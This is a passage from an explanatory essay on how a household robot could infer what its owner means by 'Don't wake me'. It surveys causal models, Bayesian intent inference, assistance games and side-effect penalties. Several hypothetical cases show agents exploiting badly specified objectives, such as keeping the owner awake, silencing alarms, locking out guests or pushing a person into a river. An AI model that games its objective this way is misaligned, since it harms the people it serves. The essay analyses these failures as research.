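The same model also tells the robot what the complaint implies for situations that the owner never mentioned. Suppose a guest asks the robot for a smoothie while the owner is asleep. The blender is in the kitchen downstairs, but it is loud enough to hear at the bedside. We add a variable B for running the blender and let N cover noise from any of the robot's machines:

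N = (V and U and not Q) or B

The rule for W stays the same. In the table, the robot follows the instruction by avoiding actions that make waking more likely. The last column shows what it would do if it had learned only to avoid vacuuming and other noisy work upstairs, in any mode.

| New case | Chance of waking if the robot goes ahead | Chance if it does nothing | Robot with the causal model | Robot that blames "upstairs" |
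|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender downstairs, owner asleep | 1 | 0.1 | Waits | Goes ahead |
| Normal vacuuming upstairs, house empty | 0 | 0 | Goes ahead | Refrains |
| Quiet vacuuming upstairs, owner asleep | 0.1 | 0.1 | Goes ahead | Refrains |
| Normal vacuuming upstairs, owner asleep with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Needs to know how bad waking is | Refrains |

The robot that blames "upstairs" gets the first three cases wrong. It wakes the owner with the blender and twice leaves the floor dirty for no reason. The robot with the causal model gets them right because the complaint is about waking, and the model contains the steps that lead to waking. But this robot can apply the complaint only to causes already in its model. It could not learn from the complaint that blenders are loud, so somebody had to add B to the rule for N, or the robot had to discover the connection.

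Moving the robot to another house raises a harder question, because the rules may change. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when a causal finding from one setting also holds in another. Their method requires a causal diagram that marks where the two settings may differ. In Pearl's example, an advertising agency wants to predict the effect of an online advertisement in Arkansas from studies in other places. A study from Boston carries over directly, because Boston differs from Arkansas only in something that affects neither who sees the advertisement nor who buys. The agency has to adjust the Los Angeles study for age, because people there are younger. The Honolulu study cannot supply the whole effect, because the difference there acts directly on buying, but it still helps to show how many people click on the advertisement.

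A flat with thinner walls changes only the rule for N, and a new owner who sleeps through anything changes only the rule for W. In either case the robot has to relearn one rule and can keep the other. Pearl admitted in 2018 that he had no successful case study of a complicated transfer to offer, because the methods were too new.

### Learning the wrong lesson

A learner that blames "upstairs" mistakes something that merely accompanies the cause for the cause, an error called causal misidentification. Hellström describes an example from imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying people. A self-driving car learns when to brake from a human driver's braking and images from a camera inside the car. If the images also show the brake indicator lamp, the car may learn to brake when the lamp is lit, although the lamp lights up because the driver is braking.

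Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured a related problem in reward models. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train language models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the preferences with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, but they did not show the reward model either score.

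They then varied how strongly the two qualities went together in training. Some test answers had the same correlation as the training data. In others the correlation was negative, so more truthful answers tended to follow instructions less well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
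| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem hardly shows on the ordinary test, where accuracy falls by less than two points from the top row to the bottom. When the two qualities don't occur together, accuracy falls by almost seven points. The correlation was 0.63 in the full dataset from which the answers came, so the third row is close to what a developer would face.

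A learner needs examples in which one feature occurs without the other to separate the effects of the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's training data contained some such examples, so a large enough dataset would in principle have solved the problem. They did not test perfect correlation, which they consider unrealistic. But a robot that has received only one complaint faces perfect correlation, because its only incident was upstairs, before dawn and loud.

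A second experiment resembles a household in which one person complains about noise and another about dirt. Some labellers judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and in the extreme case each group saw only prompts of its own kind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether a reward model could predict how one group would judge answers to the other group's prompts. All three of their designs had an accuracy of just under 55%. Accuracy improved when they mixed the prompts more evenly in training, and at most levels of mixing it also improved when the network's structure kept the features of an answer separate from the labeller's aims. They recommend deliberately collecting data that breaks up correlations such as the one between a labeller's aims and the kind of prompt they see.

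A robot could follow this advice without waking anybody. While the owner is at work, it could learn the rule for N by leaving a microphone beside the bed and vacuuming upstairs and downstairs in both modes. Hellström describes a humanoid robot that similarly learned by experiment that an object's colour doesn't affect how much water it displaces. To test the rule for W, however, the robot would have to wake the owner on purpose, so it would need to get that knowledge from another source.

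These results support the need for causal knowledge more than the need for an explicit causal model. They concern text, not robots, and they show that a learner can pick up the wrong feature when its data do not distinguish it from the right one. A robot that had learned that noise wakes people, even if only from reading, would have a reason to prefer "loud" to "upstairs".

### Several changes would have worked

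The main objection to this view is that the robot cannot tell from the model which change the speaker wants. In the earlier example, the person stays asleep with probability 0.9 whether the robot moves downstairs, switches to quiet mode or does not vacuum, so the model gives no reason to prefer any of these options.

Choosing the change with the highest probability makes the problem worse, because the loophole of never letting the owner fall asleep scores 1, higher than any of the three sensible changes. The model predicts the effect correctly, but it contains nothing about why the owner wanted to sleep.

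A defender can reply that the model at least narrows the choice. How much it does so depends on whether we count settings or rules. The robot controls V, U and Q, which have eight possible settings. Only one of them makes the loud noise that wakes a sleeper, so the model rules out one setting and leaves seven. But it rules out two of the four rules that the robot might have learned from the complaint. The upstairs rule and the night rule both forbid vacuuming in an empty house, where it cannot wake anybody, so the robot can reject them. The robot still cannot choose between the noise rule and the guardian rule, because the model does not settle whether the robot is responsible for lorries.

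Adding variables helps the robot compare the remaining options. One variable could record whether the upstairs floor gets cleaned, which counts in favour of quiet mode, and another could record how thoroughly, which may count against it. The robot would then know the drawbacks of each option, but not whether the owner would prefer a quick clean now or a thorough one after breakfast.

Pearl would probably answer that the model should include the speaker too. He expects empathy to follow once a machine can reflect on its own actions, because understanding another agent relies on the same computations. Hellström likewise treats mind reading as a search for causes. His example is a care robot that sees somebody take juice from the refrigerator. The person may be thirsty, fetching it for a guest, throwing it away because it is old, or cleaning the refrigerator, so the robot needs context to tell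 which. In the same way, the complaint is an effect, and what the owner wants is one of its causes.

Even with the model extended in this way, the robot cannot determine which of the two the owner wants. An owner who wants quiet cleaning before dawn and an owner who wants no cleaning until nine would both have said, "You shouldn't have woken me up." To tell them apart, the robot needs other evidence about what this owner is trying to achieve.

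## The view that the robot must infer what the speaker wants

Another of the four views is that the robot should treat the complaint as evidence about the person who made it. Owners who want different things might make the same complaint, but not necessarily equally often, and they would probably do different things next. A robot could use these differences to estimate what its owner wants.

### Why a cooperative speaker would choose these words

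The philosopher Paul Grice set out the underlying idea in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that hearers expect speakers to cooperate by giving enough information but not too much, saying what they believe, keeping to the point and being clear. If a remark taken literally falls short of this, hearers look for a further meaning that would explain why a cooperative person made it. In one of Grice's examples, a passer-by tells a man who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be useless if the garage were closed, so the man concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open.

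The robot's owner could have said "Stay downstairs" or "Not at this hour", which are just as short. The owner mentioned the waking instead, which suggests that this was the concern. The owner also did not mention giving up clean floors upstairs, and a cooperative speaker with such an unusual wish would have said so.

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) gives two reasons why people leave things out of instructions. They assume that the listener knows what they are trying to do, and they weigh precision against the effort of saying more. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of somebody who asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" A book and a coat are on the sofa, and either would help. There are other books all over the room, but no other coat. The robot should pass the book, because "from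 the sofa" distinguishes it from the other books, whereas a speaker who wanted the coat could simply have asked for the coat.

### A calculation with the four rules

Bayes' theorem turns Grice's question into arithmetic:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(meaning) × P(words | meaning)

The probability of a meaning, given the words, is proportional to its prior (how likely it was beforehand) times its likelihood (the chance that a speaker who meant it would choose those words). The table applies this to the four rules the robot might learn from the complaint, with made-up priors and likelihoods. The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.435.

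| Rule the owner has in mind | Prior | Likelihood of the complaint | Product | Probability after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs rule | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Night rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Noise rule | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Guardian rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The likelihoods do not add up to 1 because each belongs to a different imagined speaker. Someone who objected to vacuuming upstairs in itself would rarely mention being woken, while someone who objected to noise during sleep would often mention it. The result also depends on the priors. If all four rules had started out equally likely, the noise rule would have reached only 0.52 and the guardian rule 0.26.

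The robot needs a good deal of causal knowledge to set these numbers, because Bayes' theorem only specifies how to combine them. The prior for the upstairs rule is low because floors get dirty unless somebody cleans them. The prior for the guardian rule is low because sleeping through an alarm clock causes problems. The likelihood for the noise rule is high because vacuum cleaners make noise and noise wakes people. A robot that didn't know that noise wakes people would see no connection between wanting quiet and complaining about being woken, so it might set this likelihood at 0.05. The night rule would then have the highest probability, at 0.38, and the noise rule would fall to 0.29.

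Instead of making up the likelihoods, a robot can calculate them from a model of how speakers choose their words. One family of models, called Rational Speech Acts, starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. An imaginary speaker then prefers words that are short and that would lead this listener to the right meaning. The real listener reasons about that speaker. In HandMeThat, a collection of test problems for robots, the simulated person speaks according to this formula:

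P(words | meaning) ∝ exp(2 × [log P(listener picks the meaning | words) − number of details mentioned])

Suppose the coat and the book are on the sofa, two more books are elsewhere in the room, and the person is equally likely to want any of the four objects. A literal listener who hears "the one on the sofa" has a 0.5 chance of picking the right object. For somebody who wants the coat, "the coat" takes no more effort to say and always identifies it, so they say "the one on the sofa" with probability 0.14. Somebody who wants the book on the sofa has no such alternative and says it with probability 0.26. The listener should therefore favour the book by about two to one. HandMeThat repeats this reasoning ten times, with each speaker anticipating a slightly cleverer listener.

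### This morning or every morning

If the owner shouts "Go downstairs!", the robot must decide whether this applies only that morning or every morning. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied this problem using flight bookings in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. A customer who says "the JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may only be choosing the best flight on the screen.

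Lin and colleagues model the customer's words as a mixture of the two:

P(words | preferences, flights) = α × P(words pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words describe the preferences)

They call α the speaker's "nearsightedness". The speaker cares only about the present choice when α = 1, and only about helping the listener with future choices when α = 0. The program starts with all preferences equally likely and updates their probabilities after each remark.

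Lin and colleagues paired online workers as customer and assistant. Each customer received randomly generated preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and had to get the assistant to book the best of three flights. The workers produced 2,568 remarks in 813 games. The researchers then tested how often the program, using its estimate of the customer's preferences, picked the best of three new flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

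| What the program learned from | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words picked out (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of preferences (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |

A program given three of the eight preferences exactly and no information about the others would score 60.2%. The combined model therefore learned something useful, but its advantage over the model that used only descriptions was small. A program that always picked the right one of the two simpler models would have scored 62.9%. Lin and colleagues found it hard to tell from the words alone when a remark expressed a lasting preference.

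Descriptions helped most at the start. Later, customers tended to repeat the features they cared about most, but each new choice of flight still revealed something about the others. A household robot might likewise learn the main point from the first complaint and the details from watching what its owner does. The experiment probably makes the task look easier than it is, because the test games were the 91 in which the workers had communicated best.

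### Combining words with actions

Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want quiet cleaning before dawn or no cleaning until nine, and would be equally likely to make the same complaint in either case. The complaint then leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. But suppose the owner also gets up, presses the quiet button and goes back to bed. If an owner who welcomes quiet cleaning would do this with probability 0.6, and one who wants no cleaning until nine would do it with probability 0.1, the robot can be 86% sure that quiet cleaning is welcome.

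Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system that reasons in this way. Their system, CLIPS, works in five steps:

1. It lists the goals the person might have.
2. For each goal, it plans what the person and the robot would do together to reach it.
3. It calculates how likely the person's actual movements are under each plan, assuming that people usually but not always take efficient actions.
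4. It works out which parts of each plan the person might ask for, and a language model estimates how likely the actual sentence is as a way of asking.
5. It updates the probability of each goal and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them.

The robot must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. A robot that has been standing still might reason that, under a joint plan, it would have moved if the person had needed help, and conclude that the person needs none. A vacuuming robot could make the same mistake by concluding that nobody wanted the floors cleaned because it had spent a week on its charger. CLIPS avoids this mistake by using Pearl's do-operator to treat the robot's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about the person's goal.

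Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person needs coloured keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to work out to bring three of each. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the person's true goal.

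| Method | Key puzzles | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, with words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | Not tested |
| 100 human participants | 0.67 | Not tested |

The probabilities the system assigned to the different goals in the puzzles correlated with the participants' judgements at 0.93. The system also filled in incomplete requests. When a person asked for one red key but needed two, it fetched both. When a person asked it to open a red door and there were two, it chose the door that led to both gems that could still be the person's goal.

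GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, dates from 2023, so its low score is weak evidence about current models. The model also received only the last frame of each animation, whereas human participants saw the whole sequence. The comparison between CLIPS and its own reduced versions is fairer, and it shows that words and actions together reveal more than either alone. But the programmers had given CLIPS the rules of its small world, including which keys open which doors. Without this causal knowledge, it could not have planned for any goal and so could not have inferred one.

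### Inferring the intention before acting

HandMeThat tests the same ability in a larger setting. Each episode describes a simulated home in text, usually with more than 200 movable objects. The robot reads what a person has done so far and then receives a request, such as "Can you hand me that one on the table please?" If the person has just taken fruit from the refrigerator to slice, "that one" is probably the knife. The problems come in four levels:

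- Level 1: the request is unambiguous.
- Level 2: the robot must also infer the person's goal from their actions.
- Level 3: the robot must also consider why the person chose those words.
- Level 4: the request remains ambiguous even then.

Wan, Wu and colleagues used an updated version of HandMeThat to test FISER, a method that makes a program state what the person wants before it chooses an action. They applied it to GPT-4 Turbo, a large OpenAI model, and to a neural network with about five million parameters that they trained from scratch on HandMeThat episodes. The table gives success rates. For both GPT-4 Turbo columns, the prompt included background information about the task.

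| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo with FISER | Small network | Small network with FISER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 80% | 77.7% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 25% | 36% | 55.3% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 40% | 13% | 18% | 36.3% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 30% | 9% | 17% | 38.3% | 42.7% |

Stating the intention first helped both programs on every ambiguous level. A version of the small network that also inferred the person's overall plan reached 51.0% on Level 4, but its score on Level 1, where the plan isn't needed, fell to 72.0%.

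The small network did better than people on the two hardest levels, probably because it had learned the patterns of the computer program that generated the simulated people's behaviour and requests, rather than because it understood human wishes better. It had been trained on tens of thousands of the program's episodes. The scoring could also penalise common sense. GPT-4 Turbo once handed a radish to somebody making soup, which counted as a mistake because the simulation did not treat radishes as a soup ingredient.

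Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, compared FISER with their own method, CEMIR, which gives the model a written description and a computer-generated picture of each step the person has taken. They tested both methods on 400 HandMeThat episodes with four models, from a small open one to GPT-5. Neither method did significantly better with any model at any level of difficulty. The strength of the model and the difficulty of the request mattered much more. The pictures were generated from text the models already had, so they added no evidence about what the person wanted. With only 100 episodes per level, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it provides no evidence that a separate step for inferring intentions has a clear advantage over other ways of prompting a strong model.

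### An ambiguous instruction with a demonstration

Showing a robot what to do can also clarify an instruction. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes somebody who wants a robot to put coffee on their desk without disturbing a video call. The person wants the robot to keep away from them and their laptop, but might not think to say so.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such cases. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. The person guides the robot arm along a path and says something like "Stay away." A language model compares this path with the shortest one between the same two points. If the person detoured round the laptop, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop." Another language model then marks which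 of the robot's 19 measurements matter for that instruction. During training, the method randomly changes the irrelevant measurements and penalises the robot's scoring function if this changes its scores.

This reduces the risk of causal misidentification, the error that would lead the vacuuming robot to treat being upstairs as the problem. The owner could help in a similar way by steering the robot along its usual route, switching the motor off outside the bedroom and on again further along. The robot still passes the bedroom and only the noise stops, which is evidence for the noise rule.

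In simulation, Hwang and colleagues tested instructions that left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The language model's clarifications included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Clarification also raised the share of selected measurements that were relevant from 53% to 71%, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start. When the robot had to judge which of two paths a person would prefer, the full method's success rate was 21.4% higher than that of an earlier method trained on the ambiguous instructions. But the researchers trained their model on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which probably inflated this result. They also tested only six simple preferences, each about a single object.

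They then collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The gap in quality between the paths their method chose and the best available path was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method. Two experts gave all the demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with an untrained, irritated owner.

### Assistance games

The methods described so far infer what a person wants from what they have already said or done. An assistance game also models what happens next. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement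 learning".

Because the assistant's reward depends on what the person really wants, and not on whether it appears helpful, it has a reason to watch the person, hold back when unsure and take corrections seriously.

Earlier researchers had solved such games only when there were about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, where the person has a particular house in mind and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. With the standard learning method they tried first, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because while it knew little about the house, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points. A robot that stopped vacuuming altogether after one complaint would be making the same mistake.

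The AssistanceZero method learns to predict the person's actions and the rewards separately, then uses both predictions to plan. A simulated builder working alone completed an average of 70.8% of the house in 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, the average rose to 79.8%, and the builder needed only 158 actions. Real people also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert.

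The assistant built the walls of a house too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others by itself. It had worked out from a single correction what was wrong with a whole set of actions, as Pearl wants his robot to do. But the player's correction was an action in a game with simple rules, so the assistant did not have to interpret a sentence, and it had practised on many similar houses.

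### Speakers who are confused or mistaken

All of this depends on a realistic model of the speaker. A person who has just woken up may not choose their words carefully. The usual reply is that the model can allow for mistakes. CLIPS has a rationality parameter, β, which sets how strongly people in the model prefer efficient actions. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β increases they approach perfect efficiency. CLIPS treats β as another unknown rather than fixing it in advance.

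Random mistakes have little effect on the four-rule calculation. Suppose the sleepy owner picks a remark without thinking half the time, and that this produces the actual complaint with probability 0.1 whichever rule they have in mind. The probability of the noise rule then falls only from 0.83 to 0.79. If the owner always picked remarks at random, the robot would be left with its priors, which already favoured the noise rule.

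Systematic errors are more serious than random ones. Angry owners who shout "Never touch that thing again!" consistently overstate what they want, so a robot that allowed only for random mistakes would take the order too seriously. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) criticise the standard model because people can be biased or short-sighted and may not know what they want. They replace it with a language model that plays a person with a given goal, and measure how likely the model is to produce the actual remark. The language model has been trained on many angry complaints, so its estimates may be more realistic than a formula's. Laidlaw and colleagues also moved away from a purely rational model. Their best simulated builders combined planning with imitation of real players.

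Bayes' theorem can only divide the probability among the meanings on the robot's list, so if the right one is missing, the robot will favor a wrong one. To address this, Ma and colleagues add an "Unspecified Goal", which stands for a person with no particular goal. If a remark fits this better than any goal on the list, the program uses a language model to generate new ones. If the owner said only "It's Sunday", for example, all four rules might fit badly, and the robot could consider whether the owner wants a day without housework.

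Tests of the method on grocery shopping and simulated household tasks, with a language model playing the user, had mixed results. Human judges preferred its results to those of a version that kept a list of goals but did not calculate their probabilities. They saw no significant improvement over a version that had no list and chose its actions directly from the conversation.

The speaker and the robot may also have different pictures of the situation. Suppose the quiet mode was broken last week, and a technician has repaired it without the owner's knowledge. The owner says, "No vacuuming before nine." The robot reasons that an owner who welcomed quiet cleaning would have said "Use quiet mode" and would have ruled out all vacuuming with a probability of only 0.1, compared with 0.8 for an owner who wanted none. If both kinds of owner were equally likely beforehand, the chance that quiet cleaning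 is welcome falls to 0.11. But an owner who thinks that quiet mode is broken would say the same thing in either case, so the chance should have stayed at 0.5. The robot went wrong by assuming that its owner knew what it knew. (Owners who have never considered a factor at all raise a further problem, which a later section discusses.)

HandMeThat has a similar flaw. Its simulated speakers choose their words as if the listener already knew their goal, even though the robot has to guess it. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum acknowledge that this makes some Level 3 problems impossible to solve, but they kept the assumption because calculating with every possible goal would have taken too long. This assumption may help explain why people solved only 40% of the Level 3 problems in the updated version.

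Robots can also represent the two points of view separately. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together while seeing the target from different sides. For each target the person might have in view, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares the prediction with what they did. The vacuuming robot could similarly keep one record of whether quiet mode works and another of whether its owner thinks so.

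### Asking, or acting on an estimate

When the available evidence doesn't settle what the speaker wants, a robot can look for more. CLIPS cannot do this, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard asking questions as an important next step. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) deals with a robot in unfamiliar surroundings that must work out what would count as success from its instruction and what it finds there. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot chooses actions that lead people to reveal their goals. The household robot could similarly start in quiet mode one afternoon and see whether its owner objects.

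Before dawn, though, the robot cannot ask whether quiet vacuuming is acceptable without waking the person it is trying not to wake. It has to act on its estimate or leave the floor until after breakfast. In the four-rule calculation, the upstairs rule and the night rule forbid quiet vacuuming upstairs and have a combined probability of about 0.10. The noise rule and the guardian rule allow it and have a combined probability of about 0.90. So the robot should go ahead unless breaking the owner's rule would be at least about nine times as bad as leaving the floor dirty. A better estimate of what the owner meant would change that threshold, but the robot would still need to know how bad each outcome is.

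## The view that the instruction must become a precise objective

Another view is that somebody must turn "Don't wake me" into an objective, a quantity precise enough for the robot to calculate. Many robots plan or learn by looking for the actions with the highest expected score, so anything that doesn't change the score doesn't affect what they do. Even if a robot knows roughly what the owner wants, it has no plan until somebody decides how much undisturbed sleep matters compared with a clean floor.

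Suppose the robot earns 10 points for vacuuming upstairs in normal mode and 8 points for doing it in quiet mode, which cleans less well. With the earlier probabilities, normal vacuuming raises the chance that the owner wakes from 0.05 to 0.5, while quiet vacuuming leaves it at 0.05. Quiet mode gives up 2 points to lower that chance by 0.45, so it is the better choice if the penalty for waking the owner is more than about 4.4 points (2 / 0.45). If no penalty is specified, the robot behaves as if the penalty were zero.

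In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue that autonomous systems need a formal definition of harm because they lack the informal understanding that guides people. A definition also helps people find out where they disagree. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour that a human doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a doctor would have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes possible under its policy of using the software. Once both sides write down their comparisons, they can argue about which one is appropriate.

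### Five ways to write the instruction

"Don't wake me" could become any of five penalties:

- The any-waking penalty: the robot loses points whenever the owner wakes.
- The but-for penalty: it loses points if the owner wakes and would not have woken had the robot done nothing.
- The vacuum-noise penalty: it loses points if the noise of its vacuum cleaner wakes the owner.
- The actual-cause penalty: it loses points if something it did actually caused the waking, by whatever route.
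- The harm penalty: it loses points if it wakes the owner and leaves them worse off than they would have been under a baseline. A baseline is a course of events that serves for comparison, here the robot doing nothing.

Four cases show how they differ:

- Alarm: the owner's alarm clock rings at 7:00 while the robot sits on its charger.
- Fire: a fire breaks out, the smoke alarm fails, and the robot shouts until the owner wakes.
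- Light: at 5:00 the robot silently switches on a bright lamp, and the owner wakes.
- 6:59: the owner has set the alarm for 7:00, but the robot's vacuuming wakes them a minute earlier.

| Penalty | Alarm | Fire | Light | 6:59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-waking | Loses points (wrong) | Loses points (wrong) | Loses points | Loses points |
| But-for | No loss | Loses points (wrong) | Loses points | No loss (wrong) |
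| Vacuum-noise | No loss | No loss | No loss (wrong) | Loses points |
| Actual-cause | No loss | Loses points (wrong) | Loses points | Loses points |
| Harm | No loss | No loss | Loses points | Depends on the owner |

Like the guardian rule, the any-waking penalty gives the robot a reason to silence the alarm clock and, in a fire, to let the owner sleep. It doesn't even discourage the vacuuming at 6:59, because the robot would lose the same points when the alarm rang a minute later. The but-for penalty gives the robot no reason to silence the alarm, but it doesn't penalize the vacuuming at 6:59 either, because the owner was about to wake anyway. I count this as wrong in the table because the owner could still fairly say that the robot woke them.

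None of the five penalises a robot for vacuuming beside the bed all night, because an owner who never falls asleep is never woken. The harm penalty would cover this case if it dropped the condition about waking and counted any loss to the owner.

### Side effects and baselines

On the morning of the complaint, the waking was a side effect, meaning a change that the robot caused but its objective did not mention. Designers can add a penalty for each side effect they think of, but they will not think of them all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for one general penalty that would discourage any unnecessary disruption. At each step, their agent receives

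reward for the task − β × distance from the baseline

where β sets how much disruption matters. With a suitable β, an agent that has to cross a room walks round a vase, because the detour costs little. An agent that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward is large.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in simple grid worlds, and each can go wrong in a way that could also happen in a household.

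| Baseline | The robot compares the present with | What can go wrong | Household equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when it began | It takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a hungry customer cannot eat it | It silences the alarm clock |
| Inaction | How things would be if it had never acted | It rescues a vase from a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break | It wakes the owner for a flight, as requested, then tries to get them back to sleep |
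| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it had skipped only its latest action | It loses nothing for putting a vase on a belt that will break it later | It opens the window, and an hour later a lorry wakes the owner |

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects because, by the time the lorry comes, the baseline already includes the open window. Krakovna and colleagues solved this by simulating what would happen with and without the agent's latest action if it did nothing more. The robot would then lose points for the lorry's noise at the moment it opened the window. With this correction, an agent using the stepwise baseline neither interfered with the sushi nor put the vase back.

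Doing nothing can itself be a bad standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, a robot carrying a tray of glasses past the bed would drop them if it switched off, and shouting is harmless compared with the crash of falling glasses. Putting the tray down quietly would be a better default, but somebody has to specify such a default for every task.

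The penalty also needs a measure of distance. One option is to check whether the agent could still return to the baseline. Under this measure, breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred, since neither is reversible. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state. In a test where an agent had to move a box out of its way, the agent avoided pushing the box into a corner under relative reachability, but not under the simpler measure. Attainable utility, a related measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

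General measures like these may have little to do with what the owner minds. A version of relative reachability that penalizes only irreversible changes might not penalize waking the owner at all, because the owner can go back to sleep. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others and suggest learning how to weight them from human feedback.

### When the robot controls other people

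Researchers call an agent clingy if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them. A robot with the any-waking penalty is clingy because it loses points no matter who wakes the owner. For example, it has a reason to lock out a guest who is about to come home late.

An inaction baseline prevents the simplest cases, since the guest would have come home anyway. But people also react to what the robot does. Suppose it vacuums downstairs so quietly that only the guest hears it, and the guest goes up to the owner's room to complain. If the robot had done nothing, the guest would have stayed in bed, so the robot loses points for the guest's decision and has a reason to control the guest.

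The obvious remedy is to leave out whatever other people choose to do, but the robot could then message the guest at 5:00 and ask them to vacuum upstairs. The vacuuming would wake the owner and clean the floor, and the robot would lose nothing. A designer therefore has to decide which kinds of influence on people count as the robot's own doing. Asking a guest to vacuum surely should count, while making a faint noise that happens to annoy them perhaps should not. A general measure of change does not distinguish between the two.

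*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but allows any scoring function and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent is running. It offers a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. An owner might find it easier to accept one bad awakening in a hundred mornings than to choose β. However, the guarantee covers only what has been defined as a violation, so a robot that counted only vacuum noise could stay within the limit and still switch on the lamp every morning.

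*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that researchers on side effects use baselines to measure an agent's impact, not its performance. It contrasts this with a proposal to compare an agent with one that always leaves the decision to a human. That standard would be awkward for the vacuuming robot before dawn, because leaving the decision to its owner would mean waking them.

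### Penalising only some causal routes

The vacuum-noise penalty fails in the light case because it covers only one route by which the robot can wake somebody. In 2001, Pearl worked out how to measure an action's effect along chosen routes. In his method, variables respond to the action only along those routes and otherwise behave as they would have under a default action. Suppose the action is switching on the lamp, the default is doing nothing, and the chosen route runs through vacuum noise. The lamp makes no noise, so its effect along that route is zero even though it wakes the owner. The designer can add a route for light, but the robot might then wake the owner by touching their shoulder or letting in cold air.

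Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the same mathematics for a different purpose, which is to stop an agent from using certain parts of the world as a means to its goal. They call a part "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do damage by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

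In their simplest experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing in the way. The long path is worth 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the agent's score as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does:

score of an action = reward, with the delicate part as it would be under the default action

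Pushing no longer helps, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the calculation starts from the new situation.

A household robot would have a similar incentive to wake its owner if it could clean under the bed only when the bed was empty. Calculating its score as if the owner were still asleep in bed would remove that incentive. But this method would not have prevented the original incident, because Pearl's robot was not trying to wake anybody, and the method would have given it no reason to avoid doing so.

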